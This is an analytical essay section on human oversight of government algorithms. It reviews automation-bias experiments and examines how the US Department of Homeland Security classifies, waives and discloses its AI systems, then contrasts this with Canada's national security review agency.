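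In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists could see the image throughout, so access to the evidence did not prevent wrong suggestions from misleading them.

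This weakens the case for relying on an internal reviewer whose main qualification is years at a targeting desk. Experience helped the radiologists a good deal, and it may help him too, but the most experienced people in the study still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. He also has less chance to learn from his mistakes, because a border officer who leaves an innocent traveller flagged may never find out, whereas a radiologist eventually learns from a biopsy whether a patient had cancer.

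Ben Green (2022) applied such findings to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also warned that a human check can make a faulty system look legitimate and shift blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who failed to correct it. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that its planned oversight works before it uses an algorithm. Experiments since then mostly support his findings, though some results are more encouraging.

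### Officials and professionals

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants chose which schoolteacher's contract not to renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that pointed to a different choice.

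Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no automation bias. But their measure was narrower than that of Dratsch and colleagues. An official who believes every adviser equally, human or machine, would show no automation bias by that measure and would still accept the engineer's flag without question.

In their second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice against a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether or not the advice came from an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were on guard after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, officials can learn to resist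 biased advice, but it may take a national scandal, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found less resistance among private-sector professionals. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between candidates for jobs or loans with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

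The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still had some influence. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

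An American experiment produced an even larger effect. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants with similar qualifications. Without an AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose applicants of different races at about equal rates. When the AI preferred one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that a person who sees one recommendation at a time will not notice a bias across many. They are weaker evidence about the engineer's case, where the error is a false fact in her own file that a reviewer could check.

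### When reviewers do catch the machine's mistakes

A real child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers a more hopeful example. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

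The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the score. They had spoken to the person who called the hotline and could look up the family's records, so they had information that did not depend on the score.

The engineer's reviewer would be in a similar position if he had the phone company's records. The contrast with the hiring experiments suggests that what a reviewer can check matters at least as much as how carefully he reads. The hotline staff had not heard from the families either, so independent facts don't have to come from the affected person.

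### Reducing automation bias

The most familiar remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods, one of which made people wait for the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants had to choose ingredient swaps that would make a meal healthier. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these methods than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the methods mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard.

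Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's view when they disagreed with it. For an innocent traveller this is probably a good trade-off, since most flags at the border are wrong. It would be a worse one for a system that is usually right. Deciding first also can't correct a false fact in the file, such as the engineer's link to the smuggler.

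*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated cockpit made fewer mistakes of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports requiring reviewers to give written reasons, provided somebody reads them.

Reviewers need to face the same amount of paperwork whether they keep an AI's flag or remove it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check labels that an AI had suggested. Some only had to mark errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was easier. If an agency requires a memo to remove a flag but only a click to keep one, it should expect reviewers to keep too many. People who were sceptical of AI also found more errors than enthusiasts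 did, which an agency might consider when choosing reviewers.

Training is less reliable than agencies tend to assume. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model and scored 85% on average. The other half received advice with errors planted in three of the cases and averaged 73%. The trained doctors still made serious mistakes, although the course may have helped, since the study had no untrained group for comparison.

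### What hearing from the person adds

Complaints point reviewers to a file and may also add facts to it. Most of the review bodies' results combine these two effects, so they cannot show how much harder it is for a reviewer to find errors without hearing from the person.

The American watchlist figures mainly show the first effect. Reviewers changed about a third of the listings they looked at, even though applicants don't know what the government holds against them. The French regulator corrected most of the police records it checked, largely by comparing them with other official records. Reviews triggered automatically, for example after five fruitless searches, might therefore replace much of what complaints do.

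The best evidence for the second effect comes from credit reports. For a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recruited 1,001 people who had not come forward with complaints. A researcher helped each person review their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26% found at least one potentially serious error, and bureaus changed at least one report for 21% of all participants after they disputed errors. The bureaus already had the full files but had not corrected them before the disputes.

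Credit reports resemble the engineer's file in some ways, since a common error is mixing up two people's records. But the study does not show that only the person could have found these errors. No skilled reviewer first searched the same files without the person's help, and a bureau may sometimes delete a disputed entry because that costs less than checking it.

British disability benefits provide a second comparison. Tribunals have overturned a large share of the refusals that people appeal. In government figures from the 2010s, the most common reason they gave for doing so was convincing spoken evidence from the claimant. An official with the full file had usually already reconsidered the refusal and upheld it. The man whose sister hid money in his bank account is in the same position, because his explanation isn't in any record. But claimants choose whether to appeal and attend, so those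 with a convincing account are more likely to be at the hearing.

The evidence makes it very likely that hearing from people reveals some errors that file review misses. It does not show how many, and the number surely depends on the kind of error. File review may miss almost none of the errors that involve a dropped prosecution, but nearly all of those that involve an innocent bank deposit. None of the experiments on automation bias varied whether the reviewer heard from the affected person, and none of the review bodies has published a comparison of similar cases with and without an interview.

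An agency could run that comparison with complaints it has already closed. Suppose the border agency gives each of 400 closed files to two reviewers who work separately, and only one of them also sees the traveller's letter. If they agree on 380 files, and the reviewer with the letter correctly clears 15 of the other 20, the letters led to about four extra corrections per 100 cases. The travellers have already written, so the agency would not have to tell them anything.

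The result would probably understate the value of a real hearing, because these travellers wrote without knowing what they were answering. The enhanced process for the No Fly List, which can give people a summary of the reasons, would be a fairer test, but few people use it. GAO counted nine requests for more information in almost 22 months. By the end, officials had downgraded one person, and the other eight were still waiting.

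## Whether overseers keep their independence and powers

Even if an agency runs that comparison, appoints internal advocates and sends its hardest cases to an outsider, its next head could quietly stop all three. Claimants would complain within days if a benefits office closed its appeals desk, but if the border agency stopped reviewing flags that had led to five fruitless searches, the engineer would notice only that officers kept searching her. People can't defend a safeguard they have never heard of, so secret oversight depends heavily on who appoints the overseers, who pays them and who decides what they may examine.

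### How a secret system escapes oversight

Agencies usually decide for themselves whether an AI system needs extra oversight. Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, if an agency's own officials decide that an AI use isn't high-impact, the agency need not test it before deployment, arrange an independent review or offer appeals. OMB put each agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI, in charge of this process. A traveller who doesn't know that a model scored her cannot dispute how officials classified the model.

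Outsiders also struggle to see the exceptions. DHS's inspector general once found 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes records that advocacy groups obtained in a lawsuit. They show that in May 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people, was operating about 42 AI tools, but only 23 appeared in the public inventory. Some of the missing tools may have qualified for an exemption, but the public had no way to check.

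Systems also spread to new uses. A model that an agency tested on cargo may look useful for passengers, and OMB tells agencies to share with one another the AI code they develop. OMB also requires agencies to reassess a system after a significant modification, which can include a change of purpose. That rule works only if the office that borrows the model reports the new purpose.

When a mistake is discovered, each office may be able to say it did its job and blame another. In the engineer's case, the smuggling unit never recorded that its suspect had given up his phone number, a contractor may have built the model that linked the two files, and an officer followed the score. M-25-21 requires one official to sign an acceptance of a system's risks, but that official doesn't have to correct anyone's file.

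Secret reviews also leave few precedents. Suppose a reviewer decides that a phone match more than two years old is too weak to justify a search. If a court published that ruling, lawyers would cite it in the next case, but an unpublished memo helps only the engineer. The US Data Protection Review Court partly solves this problem because the Justice Department keeps the court's decisions for later panels to consult as non-binding precedent. An agency could likewise keep its internal reviews for later reviewers to consult, and publish the general rules without the facts.

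### "A principal basis" at Homeland Security

DHS is the best-documented example of an agency classifying its own systems. *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), an article in the government technology trade publication FedScoop, breaks down the inventory DHS published in January 2026. Of about 205 active AI uses, DHS listed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not. The other 46 were of a kind that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but officials had decided they were not.

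Reporting agencies put a total of 110 systems in that last category, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). DHS therefore made about two in five of these exceptions, although it reported fewer than one in ten of the government's AI uses. This is partly expected because OMB's presumptions cover much law enforcement AI. DHS did accept the label for 35 of its law enforcement uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

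For most of the 46, DHS argued that the tools don't meet OMB's definition of high-impact AI because they only support the officers who decide, so their output isn't "a principal basis" for a decision or action. A footnote in OMB's text gives this argument some support, since it accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without its output being a principal basis for it. But OMB also wrote that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a human reviewer doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on how much the reviewer relies on the output. The word "a" also allows a decision to have more than one principal basis.

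The department's surveillance towers, made by Anduril, show how this works. They watch the border and alert agents when the software detects what is probably a person. DHS says the AI is not high-impact because it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

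She is persuasive about where officers go, but less so about what happens when they arrive. An agent at the scene can see whether the software has detected a person or an animal, and any arrest will depend on what the agent learns there. Still, OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and an encounter with armed officers can be significant even for someone they let go.

The second example is Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a tool from the data company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets for ICE officers who carry out deportations. DHS says that the tool's outputs are limited to address data and that officers check the leads before deciding what to do. That check is a good safeguard if officers read the address in the original record. If they rely on the address on the screen, a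 misread document could send them to the wrong home, and the people inside would not know that software was involved.

Froude argues more generally that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. The experiments on automation bias make that a serious concern, though the child protection staff in Pennsylvania did resist wrong scores when they had other information. So an agency that relies on human review should have to measure how closely its reviewers' decisions follow the AI's output. Suppose officers search 95% of travellers with high scores and 1% of everyone else. The score is then a principal basis for the searches, even if the officers believe they are using their own judgement. If they searched only 10% of the high scorers, the agency's claim that the score isn't a principal basis would be much more credible.

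Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to M-24-10, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether an AI's output is part of the decision-making process. That test would be harder for officials to evade, but it would also cover many trivial tools, such as a search box an officer uses to find a file. M-24-10 also used the phrase "principal basis", so the loophole existed before 2025.

### Systems that moved between categories

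In July 2026, DHS posted an AI inventory update dated June 12. OMB had given agencies until April 3 to adopt the required practices for high-impact AI or safely stop using it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the old and new versions of the inventory.

Customs and Border Protection had listed a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact and described its safeguards. In the update, it moved the tool to "presumed high-impact but determined not" and deleted the descriptions without giving a reason. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow. The agency does not seem to have done so, unless it published the summary elsewhere. DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, saying that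 it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.

ICE had reported a licence plate reader as operational since September 2025, but the update lists it as a pilot. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer approves them, and the agency applies the practices where it can. ICE also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". The reclassification may reflect a real decision to scale the tool back, but ICE did not explain it.

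ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. Retirement stops new scores, but it doesn't help anyone whom ICE supervised more strictly because of an old one. Under OMB's reporting rules, an agency has to list a retired system in only one more inventory. Any duty to review past uses of the system would have to start before it drops out of the inventory.

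The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that often criticises the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told FedScoop that this was "one place where the inventory got more honest". He also credited DHS with revising its AI inventory during the year, which many agencies don't do in such detail.

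Answer Engine went live on June 11, 2026, and DHS marked the tool's appeal process "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could lead to officials detaining someone or stopping them from travelling. DHS's answer is also odd because it already runs a redress programme for travellers, and OMB allows agencies to extend an existing process to decisions made with AI. If that programme covers Answer Engine, DHS could have said that an appeal process exists.

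### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, DHS's best-known face recognition tool, had no appeal process when the department first listed it. ICE and border officers use this phone app to check who someone is. The officer photographs the person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the photograph to matching systems that Customs and Border Protection operates. ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025.

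DHS classified the app as high-impact. In the January 2026 inventory, eight months after officers began using the app, ICE reported that it had not established a process for appealing a result. It had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring the app, and had no adequate fail-safe.

By the June update, ICE reported that it had set up sufficient monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, according to EconoTimes. ICE published no monitoring results or error rate. It also wrote that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. That division of labour may be accurate, but it is bad for anyone the app misidentifies, because the agency that detained him and the agency that runs the model can each disclaim responsibility by pointing to the other's role.

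Secrecy doesn't explain why Mobile Fortify lacks an appeal. When an officer photographs someone on the street, that person knows something has happened and may have a passport at home that would prove the app wrong. In most cases, telling them how to contest the match would not reveal a hidden investigation. The engineer is worse off because she has never seen the model at work, but Mobile Fortify suggests that agencies may fail to offer appeals even when they easily could.

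### How many systems offer an appeal

OMB combines the agencies' inventories into one public file. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted the answers in it and found that agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of 445 high-impact systems.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
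| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | None | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | None | 318 |

OMB requires answers only for high-impact systems that agencies have fully deployed, and many of the 445 were probably still in development or on trial, so the 317 blanks do not mean that 317 systems lack an appeal. The 128 systems for which agencies answered give a fairer comparison. One in eight of those had an established appeal process, and about a quarter were marked "not applicable".

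Some of these answers are reasonable. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, accounts for 215 of the 445, and a patient who doubts an AI's reading of a scan needs a second doctor more than a formal appeal. The figures are also a little old, since DHS's totals in the file match its January inventory and FedScoop reports that several agencies added details around the April deadline.

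AI Analytics gives "Appeal Precluded by Law" as an example of the phrases agencies use in their answers, though it does not count those answers separately. M-24-10 required alternative oversight for systems with that answer. OMB's form has no question about what an agency does instead of offering an appeal, so the public cannot tell whether anyone reviews those decisions.

The file also has only 24 entries whose details agencies withheld, and the summary shows none from the Treasury, although the IRS alone keeps dozens of AI uses out of public reports. Agencies apparently leave most secret systems out altogether. The count of 16 therefore covers the more visible part of the government's AI, and people affected by the rest are unlikely to have better access to an appeal.

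### The power to waive the rules

An agency that accepts that a system is high-impact can still avoid particular duties. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific system. The officer must first assess the system's risks and find in writing that complying would make people less safe or less well protected overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew it each year and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

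Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by April 3, 2026. For a system they withhold from the public, they need to publish only the number of requirements they have waived. OMB, which is outside the agency, would still know the reasons, but it is part of the White House staff and doesn't represent the person affected.

The DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's chief AI officer broader power, including the power to waive the directive's prohibitions. Wilkinson quotes Bowman's objection that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". According to Bowman, waivers don't expire, don't need review by the privacy and civil rights offices, and don't have to be disclosed to Congress or the public.

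A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the officer should not be able to use the directive to avoid M-25-21's conditions. The new waiver power matters most for rules DHS made for itself, such as its ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

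A contract that ICE awarded in September already tests the ban. The $125 million contract is for services that would let ICE monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's rules apply to AI in that work, and that its information office will assess whether the contractor's AI complies with the directive. Wilkinson does not report that the chief AI officer has waived the ban. A department may need some way to set aside a rule in an emergency, but it could have required a second signature and an end date for any waiver.

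The directive also narrows the job of the department's chief privacy officer, who previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure that it complies with them. The new wording gives the officer less support for objecting to a lawful system that leaves people with less privacy than before.

### Checking the inventory

GAO's two assessments of the DHS inventory seem to conflict. GAO recommended in 2023 that DHS complete its inventory, and found gaps in the version DHS sent in response. In February 2026, according to EconoTimes, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information.

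In October, two Brennan Center researchers argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, also object that the public cannot use the inventory to assess particular systems' risks and effects.

The two assessments covered different things. GAO checked whether the department had supplied the required information, not whether any system was accurate. An entry such as "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" fills in the field but does not show how often Mobile Fortify is wrong. GAO also made its finding months before the June update, in which DHS removed some of its earlier answers.

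The inventory has improved in other ways. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* calls an earlier edition a significant achievement because it listed 158 active AI uses, up from 67 listed in 2023. Congress and journalists can ask about a system once they know it exists, but a longer list doesn't protect the engineer unless someone has the power to follow it up.

### The overseers themselves

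Four days after the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its watchlist report in January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democrats among its four members. The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot issue reports or open investigations as a board. Congress had given the Board access to relevant records from any federal agency, but that right was of limited use with only one member left.

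Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law gives members six-year terms but does not expressly forbid the president from removing them earlier. A federal judge ruled for them in May 2025, reasoning that Congress had intended the Board to be independent. He noted that in 2007 Congress had deleted a provision that members serve "at the pleasure of the President". An appeals court suspended the ruling that July, which kept both men out of office while the government appealed.

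The Board members' position has weakened since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the Supreme Court sided with the president even though the Federal Trade Commission's governing law restricts removal. The Board's governing law contains no such restriction, so its members seem unlikely to win stronger protection.

Vacancies can disable such a body, as removals can. The Board also lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018 because nobody had filled its empty seats. Disabling the Board also affects the US Data Protection Review Court. President Biden's order creating that court asked the Board to review each year whether the redress process was working properly, including whether the court got full access to the information it needed. An outsider who sees only the court's standard sentence cannot carry out that review.

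In March 2025, DHS moved to eliminate almost all of the roughly 150 jobs in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, along with two smaller ombudsman offices. It said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and added bureaucratic hurdles. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would continue to perform the duties required by statute.

The cuts show a weakness in the law that requires ten agencies to have a privacy and civil liberties officer. The law protects the officer's access to files but sets no minimum number of staff to review them. This office would have been a natural place for the engineer's internal review, but with most of its staff gone, it could hardly examine 600 travellers' files a year, even with full access to them.

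The DHS inspector general kept the post when President Trump dismissed about 17 other inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law, but did not reinstate the dismissed officials. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the DHS inspector general has examined the department's AI and warned that weak governance increases the risk to people's rights. Such audits can still reveal a faulty system, but inspectors general can only recommend changes, and they now know that the notice rule gives them little protection from dismissal.

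### Canada's review agency

Canada more firmly protects its main national security reviewer, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which Parliament created in 2019. The government appoints its members for terms of up to five years, after the prime minister consults opposition leaders, and can remove them early only for cause. By law, they can see any information held by a department that relates to a review, including classified material and legal advice. The main exception is confidential cabinet papers.

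The review agency can examine national security work in any federal department, so moving a system from an intelligence service to a border office does not remove it from review. It has examined how Canada's border agency uses airline data to select passengers for closer checks, and found that the border agency could not always justify the characteristics it used, which created a risk of discrimination. The reviewers could establish this from the border agency's own records, without waiting for a traveller to complain.

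A reviewer with these rights could ask for every rule in the engineer's model and the evidence behind it, and the head of the border agency could not dismiss the reviewer for asking. But the reviewer could not clear her name, because the Canadian agency makes recommendations and cannot order a department to follow them. A government could also leave seats empty or underfund the agency, though it would have to change the law in public to take away the reviewers' access.
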